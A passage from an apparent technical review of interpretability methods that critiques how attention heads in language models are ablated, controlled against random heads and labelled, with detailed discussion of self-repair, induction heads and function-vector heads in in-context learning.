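Removing the four candidates raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.117, and removing the four control heads raises it by 0.096. The two sets matter about equally for general prediction, but only the candidates matter for ordinary retrieval. This contrast is better evidence that the candidates have a specific role than the fall in accuracy alone.

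However, control heads that have little effect on one test can have a sizeable effect on another. Removing the controls raises accuracy on the harder test from 0.221 to 0.340, a larger change than removing the candidates causes.

### One head or several

Ablating the four heads one at a time lowers retrieval accuracy by 0.012, 0.036, 0.071 and 0.247, a total of 0.366. Ablating them together lowers it by 0.692, nearly twice as much. A researcher who tested them only one at a time would have dismissed L0H3 and probably L0H6.

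A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model outputs the right code if the heads together add more than 5 to that code's logit, and each of four heads adds 2. Removing any one head reduces the total from 8 to 6, so the answer is still right, but removing two reduces it to 4, and the answer is wrong. Ablating the heads one at a time therefore makes each seem useless, although the four together determine the answer.

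Ablating one head in this example does not change how the others behave. The same is true within seed 42's group, because all four heads are in layer 0 and work in parallel. The extra damage must come from how their outputs add up or from later layers. Logits would help to separate these explanations. If the outputs simply add, the changes in the code's logit from ablating each head alone would sum to the change from ablating all four, even though the changes in accuracy do not. The preprint gives only accuracy for these ablations.

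Xu concludes that the full effect requires removing all four heads. The experiment doesn't show this, because it didn't test removing pairs or triples, and removing L0H15 with one other head might have been enough. Xu also says that no single head is sufficient, but the experiment doesn't show this either. To test whether a head is sufficient, one would have to keep it and remove the others.

In the later study, Xu writes that the effect of a group is approximately the sum of the single effects. The results for seed 42 are inconsistent with this, and so are the study's own figures. On the task of recalling which city a person lives in, removing any one of five heads from Pythia 1B improves accuracy by 13 to 23 percentage points. The sum would be at least 65 points, but accuracy starts at 49.0% and can rise by at most 51 points. Ablating the group raises it by 37.4 points. In OLMo, five single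 effects on the same task add up to a loss of about 20 points, while ablating the group lowers accuracy by 26.6 points.

The summed losses from removing heads one at a time can also match the loss from removing them together by accident. On the harder retrieval test, seed 42's individual losses add up to 0.097, and removing the group lowers accuracy by 0.092. But accuracy on this test starts at 0.221 and removing the whole layer only lowers it to 0.132, so it has little room to fall further. Near a floor or a ceiling, additivity is almost no evidence of how the heads work together.

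A group result can also hide heads that contribute little. When Xu removed six heads together from the 124-million-parameter model, induction accuracy fell from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing any one of three induction heads alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, but removing any one of the other three lowered it by at most 1 point. The effects of opposing heads, such as name-movers and negative name-movers, can cancel out completely in a group ablation. Researchers therefore need single ablations to see what each head does and a group ablation to detect redundancy.

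Another option is to lower the selection threshold in steps and ablate every head above it each time. In Pythia 410M, ablating the eight heads with an induction selectivity above 100 reduces accuracy from 3.7% to 0.10%, and ablating the 11 above 50 reduces it to zero. Plotting accuracy against the number of heads ablated shows how many it takes to remove the behaviour. But ablating more heads usually does more damage whichever heads they are, so this curve needs to be compared with one for random sets of the same sizes. Once accuracy reaches zero, it can't fall further, so lowering the threshold again can't show whether the added heads matter.

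### Random heads from the same layers

A matched-random control ablates the same number of heads from the same layers, but none of the candidates. Matching by layer matters because some layers affect the output more than others. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* pairs this control with an ablation of every head in those layers, which Xu calls an upper bound. The behaviour seems to depend on the candidates in particular if ablating them has a large effect, ablating the random heads has little effect, and ablating every head in those layers has not much more effect than ablating the candidates alone.

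In seed 42, removing the four candidate heads lowers accuracy by 0.692, and removing the whole layer lowers it by 0.714. Removing the control heads has no effect. Xu infers that the other 12 heads in layer 0 contribute essentially nothing to retrieval. That doesn't follow, because accuracy is already close to its floor once the four are gone. Removing the other 12 heads and keeping the four would test the inference, but Xu doesn't report that experiment.

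The upper bound isn't strict either. If a layer contains heads that push against the right answer, removing the whole layer can do less harm than removing only the helpful heads. Removing a whole layer can also do harm for reasons unrelated to retrieval. Removing layer 0 from seed 42 more than doubles the loss on ordinary text, so the low retrieval accuracy partly reflects general damage to the model.

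#### Why one draw is not enough

Xu used a single random set for most of the early results. To check this, Xu took all heads with an induction selectivity of at least 10 and drew eight more random sets of the same size from the same layers.

| Model | Accuracy without ablation | Original draw | Mean of eight new draws | Range of new draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
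| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

The original draw in Pythia 1B suggests that removing random heads makes the model nine times better at induction, but the lowest new draw suggests that removing them reduces its accuracy by 84%. Both draws took the same number of heads from the same layers. Xu tried three further ablations to explain the 36.05% and found no consistent cause.

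Xu recommends at least five draws when the random effect is large or has an unexpected sign, and considers one draw adequate when the effect is small. But one draw can't show how much the draws vary. In Pythia 1B, a single set could easily have given a result near the baseline, leaving no apparent reason to draw more.

Ten draws, which Xu used in the later study, are much better but still few. If the candidates are no different from random heads, the probability that they do more damage than all $m$ random sets is $1/(m+1)$, or 9% for ten draws. Reaching 5% takes 19 draws, and each additional draw requires only another run of the evaluation.

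The evidence that induction depends on previous-token heads has another problem. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports random controls of 4.40% in Pythia 1B, 2.20% in OLMo 1B and 1.30% in OLMoE, both for ablating three or four induction heads and for ablating eight or nine previous-token heads. Different random sets would be very unlikely to agree to two decimals in all three models. Xu probably reused the induction-head controls, in which case the previous-token ablations have no control of the right size.

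#### Candidates in layer 0

Every later layer uses layer 0's output, so damage there can spread through the whole model. When Xu tested OLMo 1B on sequences such as days and numbers, the top five candidates were all in layer 0. Removing them lowered performance by 80.5 percentage points. Removing five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. Removing the candidates does more harm than removing most random sets, but most of the damage seems to come from losing any five heads in that layer.

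The layer also has few heads to draw controls from. OLMo has 16 heads per layer, so only 11 remain after setting aside the five candidates, and two random sets of five share more than two heads on average. Ten draws from this layer therefore provide less independent evidence than ten draws spread over several layers.

Layer 0 doesn't always cause this problem, since removing random layer-0 heads from seed 42 barely affected retrieval. If removing the randomly drawn heads does heavy or very uneven damage, the problem is present, and researchers can test the heads one at a time or try to change only the information that the candidates are supposed to carry.

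#### How to compare with the control

Xu divides the candidates' effect by the average random effect. This ratio becomes unstable when the random effect is close to zero. Removing five name-mover candidates from OLMoE lowers its IOI score by 18 points, against a random average of 0.5, and Xu reports a ratio of 34. Removing the S-inhibition candidates from Pythia lowers its score by 33 points, against a random average of 4.4, for a ratio of 7.4. Although OLMoE's ratio is much larger, its effect is 3.4 standard deviations of the random draws away from the random average, compared with 3.9 for Pythia.

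The ratio also ignores the sign of the change in accuracy. In OLMo, ablating a single random draw of heads improved IOI accuracy by 5 points, so Xu called the S-inhibition candidates' advantage over random heads essentially infinite. Over ten draws, ablating random heads lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, and the ratio is 4.8.

Li and Subramani avoid the division by subtracting one accuracy from the other and scaling by the baseline:

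$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without candidates}}{\text{baseline accuracy}}.$$

For seed 42 this gives $(0.847-0.151)/0.843 \approx 0.83$. This calculation still works when the random effect is near zero, but a single draw gives only a rough estimate of that effect.

Their study also shows a limit of random controls. A set of heads may matter more than random heads because every task needs it. Li and Subramani tested this by ablating circuits found for other tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and school science questions. Ablating a task's own circuit usually did more damage than ablating a random set with the same mix of components. But compared with ablating another task's circuit, it did only 0.7 percentage points more damage when circuits were found with one method, and 5.4 points more with a second method.

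Most of the overlap came from MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads, so the result may not carry over to sets that contain only heads. The control is still worth using, because ablating the candidates for another task is a stricter test of the claim that some heads perform IOI than ablating random heads.

### When later components compensate

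An ablation can also understate a head's importance, because later parts of the model may compensate. In the best-known case, ablating all three name-movers in GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors spare capacity, but they didn't test this.

The backup name-movers explain only part of the self-repair in IOI. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two negative name-movers account for 39% of it. Ablating the name-movers leaves these two heads with less to suppress, so the right answer recovers.

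*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls this kind of compensation anti-erasure. In its example, an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. In this case, ablation gives the first component's net effect, and direct logit attribution overstates it.

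An ablation with no effect can therefore have quite different causes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), by McGrath and colleagues, illustrates this with a toy model. A head's output $x$ normally equals a signal $u$ from the prompt, and a later component adds $f$, so that the final output is $y = x + f(x,u)$. Two choices of $f$ make the ablation $x=0$ harmless:

$$f_{\text{erasure}} = -x, \qquad f_{\text{repair}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u,\\ u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

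With erasure, $y$ is 0 before and after the ablation, so the head never influenced the answer. With repair, $y$ is $u$ both before and after, because the later component takes over. We can distinguish the two by changing the prompt, since $y$ changes with $u$ only under repair.

#### Measuring it

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text instead of one task. They resample-ablated one head at a time and compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution:

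$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. For many heads in Pythia 1B, measured over a million tokens, removing the head lowered the logit by less than its direct contribution. The same result appeared in other models, mainly for heads in later layers.

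The compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Correcting ablation results by a fixed percentage would therefore not work.

Some of it happens without any head or MLP changing its behaviour. The final layer norm divides the residual stream by a factor that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so everything that remains gets a boost. If $S$ and $S'$ are the factors before and after the ablation, and nothing else changes,

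$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}.$$

If the right token's logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 of that, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then ablating the head changes the logit by $0.02\times15 - 1.02\times0.5 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the layer norm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat this as a rough indication because the percentages are noisy.

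The type of ablation also affects this. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the ratio was above 1 for 90.66% with resampling, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zeroing. For another head in the last layer, zeroing sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been increasing it. So zeroing can either understate or overstate a head's importance.

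MLPs also compensate, often through a few neurons at a time. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of tokens, so there may be no fixed set of backup neurons to remove along with the head.

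#### Differences between model families

Newer work suggests that model families may react differently to an ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a layer in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 often partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two. They did not find this in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

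Patrawala and colleagues then removed one layer's contribution from the next layer's input. The next layer stopped opposing that contribution and in some cases began to write in the same direction, most strongly in early layers. They caution that removing a whole layer's output puts the model in an unnatural state, and that this boost may be unrelated to the normal correction.

They worked with whole layers, so it is unclear how much of this applies to single heads. But the IOI circuit comes from GPT-2, and researchers now look for it in OLMo, among other models. If OLMo's layers cancel or replace more of each other's output than GPT-2's do, ablating a head that does the same job could have a smaller effect in OLMo. The difference in effect size would then partly reflect how later layers respond.

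#### What path patching and resampling can do

Path patching avoids much of the problem. When Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from a name-mover head to the logits, the backup heads could not respond to the change, so the name-mover's contribution was visible even though the model could perform the task without it. In their version, the change can still pass through MLPs, which could compensate for it.

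Path patching measures what a head contributes along one path in an otherwise normal run, whereas ablation tests whether the model still performs well without the head. If a candidate name-mover has a large effect under path patching but a small one under ablation, that suggests redundancy. If both effects are small, the head probably does little along that path or elsewhere, provided the test covers the right prompts.

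Resampling helps in a more limited way, by keeping the head's output within its normal range so that the residual stream changes length less than it does with zeroing. Rushing and Nanda also suggest freezing the layer norm's scaling factor at its original value. Neither method stops later heads from compensating for the ablated ones. To prevent this, researchers can look for heads whose direct contribution rises after the ablation and remove them together with the candidates.

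The risk varies by kind of head. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. If that holds more widely, an ablation with no effect is better evidence against a candidate induction head than against a candidate name-mover.

### Xu's five outcomes

Xu proposes five outcomes for a set of candidates, whereas researchers often report only whether they found a circuit. The outcomes have the following rules.

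| Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|
| Primary cause | Largest effect of any candidate set for that task and model, leaving out saturated results, and at least 3 times the random effect |
| Secondary cause | Typically at least 10 percentage points and at least 3 times the random effect, but another set has a larger effect |
| Correlate | Little or no effect, although the heads have the expected pattern; ablating the late layers they sit in shows that the answer is already present |
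| Interferer | Removing the set improves performance, and so does removing its heads one at a time |
| Null | Within about one standard deviation of the random effect, and at most 2 times its size |

The distinction between helpful, harmful and irrelevant heads is useful because heads of all three kinds can have the same attention pattern. The rules are harder to use because they leave some results without a label, such as an effect 2.5 times the random one, and Xu's own labels don't always follow them. In the table below, signed numbers are changes in top-1 accuracy, in percentage points.

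| Candidates and task | Result | Xu's label | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo name-movers, IOI | −17; random −9.6 ± 8.8 | Secondary, partial | Ratio of 1.8 and within one standard deviation, so null by the rule |
| OLMo successor heads, sequences | −80.5; random −57.5 ± 18.1 | Primary | Ratio of only 1.4 |
| OLMoE previous-token heads, IOI | +26 | Null | A large improvement, but without the single-head effects required for an interferer |
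| OLMoE previous-token heads, greater-than | −6.0; task-specific heads −4.6 | Primary | The task-specific heads have the larger effect on logit difference |

In the last case, the model has to name a year later than a given one. Ablating the previous-token heads lowers top-1 accuracy by 1.4 points more than ablating the task-specific heads, a gap of about seven of the 500 prompts. The order reverses for the logit difference, which falls by 2.21 without the previous-token heads and by 2.33 without the task-specific heads. The rule doesn't specify which metric is "the metric of interest". It also sets no minimum effect for a primary cause, so an effect of 6 points can count as primary, while a secondary cause would typically need 10.

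The labels "correlate" and "null" are also difficult to separate. Xu describes null heads as having the right attention pattern but no causal role, which also describes a correlate. Every candidate has roughly the right pattern, because Xu selected candidates by their pattern. The only real difference between the two labels is the extra ablation of the late layers.

Ablating one set of heads at a time cannot reveal redundancy between sets, as Pythia's name-mover candidates show. Removing them raises IOI accuracy by 7 points, and removing the whole late-layer set raises it by 8, so Xu labels them correlates. But removing the S-inhibition candidates alone lowers accuracy by 33 points, and removing both sets lowers it by 53. The name-mover candidates therefore matter a good deal once the S-inhibition candidates are gone.

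"Interferer" has the clearest rule but the least evidence. Xu counts only one unambiguous case, in Pythia's recall of people's cities.

Two researchers could apply these rules as written to the same results and choose different labels. They would agree more often if they fixed the metric before seeing the results, kept the sign of each effect and replaced the ratio with the candidates' rank among at least 19 random sets. They would also need to test heads individually and in combination before calling any of them irrelevant. Even then, the labels would apply only to a set of heads on one task in one trained model.

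## Induction heads: does the pattern predict the effect?

Induction heads should be well suited to matching by pattern. The token they attend to is easy to define, many models have heads that attend to it, and several groups have ablated those heads. But researchers use induction heads to explain different behaviours. A head with a high induction score might help a model copy repeated random tokens, copy phrases in ordinary text, or learn a task from a few examples in the prompt (few-shot learning). Evidence that a head helps with one of these isn't evidence that it helps with the others.

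### Copying repeated random tokens

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu tested copying on the same 2,000 prompts used in the induction screen. In each prompt, the model should predict B after the second A. The table gives accuracy before and after zeroing the candidate heads, with the approximate number of correct prompts in brackets.

| Model | Heads removed | Before | After | After removing random heads |
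|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 2 | 4.7% (94) | 0.05% (1) | – |
| Pythia 410M | 3 | 3.7% (74) | 0.85% (17) | – |
| Pythia 410M | 8 | 3.7% (74) | 0.10% (2) | – |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 3.7% (74) | 0% (0) | – |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% (81) | 0.25% (5) | 4.40% (88) |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% (20) | 0.05% (1) | 2.20% (44) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% (96) | 0% (0) | 1.30% (26) |

On this test, the pattern is a good guide to which heads matter. In a first attempt on Pythia 410M, Xu removed the six heads that ranked highest for varied output, most of which attend to the current or previous token. Accuracy fell only to 2.1%. Removing three heads with the induction pattern instead lowered accuracy more.

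The baselines are very low, though. OLMo gives 20 correct answers out of 2,000 before the ablation and one after. A fall that large is unlikely to be noise, but it covers only the 1% of prompts on which the intact model copied. Removing three random heads more than doubled the number of correct answers, so the count also responds to changes that probably have little to do with induction.

These prompts are probably hard because only one token repeats before the model has to predict B. In ordinary text, a word is often followed by something different when it recurs, so one repeated token is weak evidence about what comes next. A longer repeated block should raise the baseline. Reporting the logit of B as well as top-1 accuracy would also help.

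Another problem with OLMoE is that removing four random heads lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points, compared with 4.8 points for the candidates. Xu suggests that the random set included heads that also contribute to induction. That set may just have been an unlucky draw, because none of Xu's nine random sets for the looser threshold of 10 lowered OLMoE's accuracy below 3.85%.

The best evidence that the pattern predicts the effect comes from the comparison with those nine sets. In Pythia 1B, OLMo and OLMoE, removing every head above the looser threshold did more damage than removing any of the nine sets. If the heads above the threshold were no different from random heads, this would happen in all three models only one time in a thousand.

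The ablations still don't show what the heads do. Removing the previous-token heads, which induction also needs, had almost the same effect on these prompts as removing the induction heads, and in Pythia 1B the two groups have no heads in common. A researcher couldn't tell from the accuracies alone which group had been removed.

### Attention scores against copying scores

Group ablations test only the heads above a threshold, so they can't show how closely pattern score and effect are related across individual heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) measured both for every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

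Their prompt is a list of random tokens, a line break and the same list again. At some point in the second list, the model should copy a token $r$ from the first. In a corrupted version of the prompt, they replaced the first list with other tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy. They then took one head's output at the position just before $r$ in the intact prompt, inserted it at the same position in the corrupted run, and measured how much more likely $r$ became:

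$$\text{token copying}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r}\Big[P(r \mid \text{corrupted},\ h \text{ restored}) - P(r \mid \text{corrupted})\Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts.

Unlike Xu's ablation, this test separates induction heads from previous-token heads. The second list is the same in both versions of the prompt, so a pure previous-token head writes nearly the same vector at this position in both runs, and inserting the vector from one run into the other changes little. An induction head attends to its target only in the intact prompt, so its vector differs between the runs.

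For the attention score, they measured how much each head attends from that position to the earlier copy of $r$. They weighted attention by the length of the value vector at each position:

$$\tilde{A}_{i,j} = \frac{A_{i,j}\,\lVert v_j\rVert}{\sum_k A_{i,k}\,\lVert v_k\rVert}.$$

Weighting attention by the length of the value vector reduces the score of positions from which the head moves little information, such as an attention sink. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on a sink with a value vector of length 0.1, and 0.2 on the target with a value vector of length 1, the target's score rises from 0.2 to 0.2/(0.08 + 0.2), or about 0.71. The weighted score therefore includes some information about the head's output, so raw attention, which most screens use, might predict copying less well.

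In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between the attention score and the copying score was $r = 0.63$, so a linear fit would account for about 40% of the variation in copying scores between heads. Feucht and colleagues found significant correlations in the other three models too, but describe the scatterplots as quite noisy. Significance is a weak result here because Llama-2-7b has 1,024 heads, and with that many, a correlation of only about 0.1 would pass the $p < 0.001$ level they report.

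A head with a high attention score can have a low copying score because of what it writes, or because it has little effect on its own and the experiment restores only one head at a time. Someone using a pattern screen would want to know what share of the heads above a given attention score have a clear copying effect. A correlation across all heads doesn't measure that share, because it also depends on the many heads that score low on both.

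#### Heads that copy whole words

Feucht and colleagues then looked for what they called "concept induction heads", which copy words instead of tokens. A tokenizer might split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". A token induction head about to copy this word attends to "w", while a concept induction head attends to the end of the word, where earlier work suggests that models store its meaning.

To find these heads, they replaced the random token in the prompt with names of people, places and other things. They restored a head's output just before the name and measured whether the name's second token became more likely at the next position. An effect on the second token, "ax", suggests that the head carried more than the first, "w". As a baseline, they repeated the test with random tokens, where the largest effects on the second token were at least three times smaller.

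In Llama-2-7b, attention to the end of the name had a correlation of 0.44 with this concept copying score, accounting for about 19% of the variation. So attention predicts copying less well for whole words than for single tokens. This may be partly because a head can attend to an earlier piece of the word if that piece is enough to guess the rest.

The outliers show that the labels are imperfect. L14H1 in Llama-2-7b has a concept copying score about ten times as high as any other head, yet restoring it raises the probability of the second token by only 0.11 percentage points. Such an extreme outlier can also strongly affect an ordinary correlation coefficient, so a rank correlation would be a useful check. L11H2 has the third-highest token copying score but also attends strongly to the ends of words. L13H23 helps copy concepts, but up to a fifth of its weighted attention goes to the next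 token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word.

Few heads are important for both kinds of copying. The two copying scores are uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models. A screen on repeated random tokens would therefore miss most concept induction heads, just as it misses the heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that match by meaning.

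### Copying in ordinary text

Xu checked whether the heads found with synthetic prompts also matter on web text. In OLMoE, removing the four induction candidates lowered top-1 accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers, and lowered the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. Xu reports an effect in the same direction for Pythia 410M. These ratios are hard to interpret without the absolute changes in accuracy and logit.

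The choice of positions also makes this a loose test of induction. Xu kept positions where the correct next token had appeared earlier in the text. A common word such as "the" would meet this condition almost anywhere in a long passage, even if nothing before it had repeated. A stricter test would require the current and next tokens to have appeared together before, and would compare the effect at those positions with the effect on other repeated tokens.

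Feucht and colleagues provide better evidence, because they used tasks that require different kinds of copying. In one, the prompt lists ten French words and then their English translations, and the model has to supply the last translation. Others require synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words, exact copies of English words or exact copies of random tokens. The researchers replaced the outputs of the strongest token-copying heads with average outputs, then did the same for the strongest concept-copying heads. The table summarises the results for Llama-2-7b.

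| Task | Token-copying heads removed | Concept-copying heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translate words | Little effect | Large fall |
| Give synonyms or antonyms | Little effect | Large fall |

Each ablation is a control for the other. If removing token-copying heads damaged the model in general, translation should suffer too. The middle row shows why an ablation on ordinary text can make induction heads seem unimportant. The model can copy a familiar word either token by token or as a unit, so it can still succeed after losing one of these ways. A search for backup heads with the original attention pattern would miss this redundancy, because the two kinds of head have different patterns.

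On longer passages, Llama-2-7b no longer repeated a sentence exactly with 32 token-copying heads removed, or about 3% of the total. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and left out the phrase "not without pleasure", but kept most of the meaning. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The other models' versions of the code weren't equivalent, so the ablation doesn't always preserve meaning.

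The separation is less clear in some models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept-copying heads also hurt the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token-copying heads hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the two kinds of head may not have fully separated, because Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion. The models also differ in other ways, so this is only a guess.

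Word length could also explain the split between tasks, since concept induction heads were defined by their effect on words with several tokens. Feucht and colleagues therefore repeated the Llama-2-7b ablations with words of fixed length. The split remained for single-token words, although it was weaker.

Feucht and colleagues chose which heads to ablate by their copying scores, so these ablations don't directly test whether choosing heads by attention pattern would work. A set chosen by attention would include some of the same heads, but with a correlation of 0.63, the two sets could differ in many others. The experiments show that some heads are necessary for verbatim copying, and attention to the next token is a reasonable but noisy way to find them.

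A head that copies repeated text may contribute little when the text repeats in a different way. The induction screen found heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo and OLMoE whose removal almost eliminated synthetic copying. When Xu removed the heads from this screen on IOI prompts, where a name occurs twice, top-1 accuracy fell by 1 percentage point in Pythia 1B and OLMoE and by 3 points in OLMo.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

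The strongest claim about induction heads is that they drive in-context learning, but researchers have measured in-context learning in two ways. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. If the model uses the earlier text well, its loss should be lower on the 500th token. Other researchers give the model several worked examples of a task and measure its accuracy on a new one.

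In small attention-only models, removing induction heads reduced how much the model's predictions improved between the 50th and 500th tokens. Removing most other heads appeared to increase that improvement. Olsson and colleagues explain that the model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or from the earlier text, so an ablation that damages the general knowledge leaves more room for the earlier text to improve predictions.

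Suppose the loss is 4.0 at token 50 and 3.6 at token 500, an improvement of 0.4. If an ablation raises these losses to 4.6 and 4.0, the improvement grows to 0.6, although the model now predicts both tokens worse. A change in this measure therefore doesn't show whether the model has become better or worse at a task.

#### Removing the heads and removing the pattern

Crosbie and Shutova tested few-shot accuracy directly in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They studied Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. In each model, they ranked heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% and 3% with average outputs from unrelated text. They used three matched random sets of heads as controls for each condition.

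In one group of tasks, the model had to decide whether a sequence of letters followed a pattern, such as "X H X H". In another, it had to recognise pairs of word categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The labels were "Foo" and "Bar", so their meanings gave no hint. When an example had the same two categories as the question, the researchers also made sure it shared no words with the question, so that copying an earlier pair exactly was less useful.

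A further experiment left the heads in place but blocked the induction pattern. At each position, the chosen heads could not attend to tokens that came directly after an earlier token similar to the current one. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples; guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Full model | Top 3% of heads removed | Pattern blocked in those heads | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
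| Repetition | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Word categories, set 1 | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| Word categories, set 2 | 99.4 | 67.2 | 81.1 | 97.7 |

Removing the high-scoring heads reduces performance far more than removing random ones. Accuracy on the repetition task falls to 59.7% when the top 1%, about ten heads, are removed, compared with 85.9% when random heads are removed. Crosbie and Shutova also report that on standard language tasks, the ablation brought performance with examples in the prompt close to performance without them.

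They conclude that blocking the pattern is about as harmful as removing the heads, or more so. The Llama-3-8B results only partly support this. With the top 1% of heads and five examples, blocking was slightly more harmful than removal on three of these five tasks. With the top 3% and ten examples, it was less harmful on all five. The word tasks allow a better comparison, because removing the heads already brings accuracy on the letter tasks close to chance. On both word tasks, blocking the pattern accounts for about 57% of the loss from removing the heads. The rest may come from other things these heads do.

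Blocking the pattern also does not show that the heads copy the token they attend to. If every example in a prompt ends with a colon and a label, and the question ends with a colon, then the tokens after the earlier colons are the labels. Blocking the pattern stops the head from reading any of them. This would disrupt a head that combined the labels into some description of the task in the same way as a head that copied one of them.

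#### Function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) argue that most of the effect comes from function vector heads rather than induction heads. Earlier work had found these heads, whose outputs carry a compact description of the task, called a function vector. Averaging these outputs over prompts for one task and adding them to a run without useful examples can make the model perform that task.

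To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed what to do. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task, $\bar{a}_h$, and measured how far the right answer $y$ recovered:

$$S_{FV}(h) = f_y(\text{shuffled},\ a_h = \bar{a}_h) - f_y(\text{shuffled}),$$

where $a_h$ is the head's output and $f_y$ is the model's output for the right answer. They averaged this score over tasks and compared it with the usual induction score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B.

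The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score have no heads in common in seven of the models, and overlap by 5% to 15% in the other five. However, in most models, function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads rank around the same percentiles for function-vector score. Removing many heads with high induction scores is therefore likely to remove some function-vector heads as well.

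Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top 1% to 20% of heads by each score. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads reduced it further. They then repeated the ablations, but when they removed heads of one type, they kept the top 2% of heads of the other type.

With this rule, the difference in effect between the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, they had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still did much more.

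The results were different on the measure used by Olsson and colleagues, the difference between early and late losses. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head did not affect this measure much more than removing random heads. In GPT-2 Medium and larger models (at least 345 million parameters), removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. Part of the disagreement between the studies therefore comes from different definitions of in-context learning.

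The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, however. Yin and Steinhardt chose induction heads by where they attend, but chose function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot tasks, so it is unsurprising that the latter matter for such tasks. To reduce this problem, they scored the heads on 26 tasks and tested them on 19 others, but both sets measure the same general ability.

The exclusion rule has a similar weakness. It removes from the induction group the heads with the largest measured effect on few-shot answers, and the remaining heads have little effect. This shows that a high induction score alone is a poor predictor of a head's contribution to few-shot learning in the larger models, though some induction heads may still contribute.

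The rule also can't explain every difference between the two experiments. In the seven models with no overlap, protecting the top 2% of function-vector heads doesn't change the results when only the top 2% of induction heads are ablated. It changes them only for larger ablations, which go further down the induction ranking and begin to include function-vector heads.

This could explain much of what Crosbie and Shutova found, because the top 3% of heads by prefix matching may include some function-vector heads. Feucht and colleagues found that in both of their Llama models, including Llama-3-8B, the head with the highest concept copying score also had the highest function-vector score by a large margin. They also found that in translation, inserting the outputs of concept-copying heads from another prompt changed which word the model translated, while inserting those of function-vector heads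 changed the language it translated into.

But the tasks differ too. In Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks, the right answer is always a label that appears in the examples, so a head that copies can supply it directly. Yin and Steinhardt describe prompts that don't contain the answer. Induction heads could plausibly matter more when the answer can be copied. To separate these explanations, someone would have to measure function-vector scores in Llama-3-8B and repeat the "Foo" and "Bar" ablations with the function-vector heads left in place.

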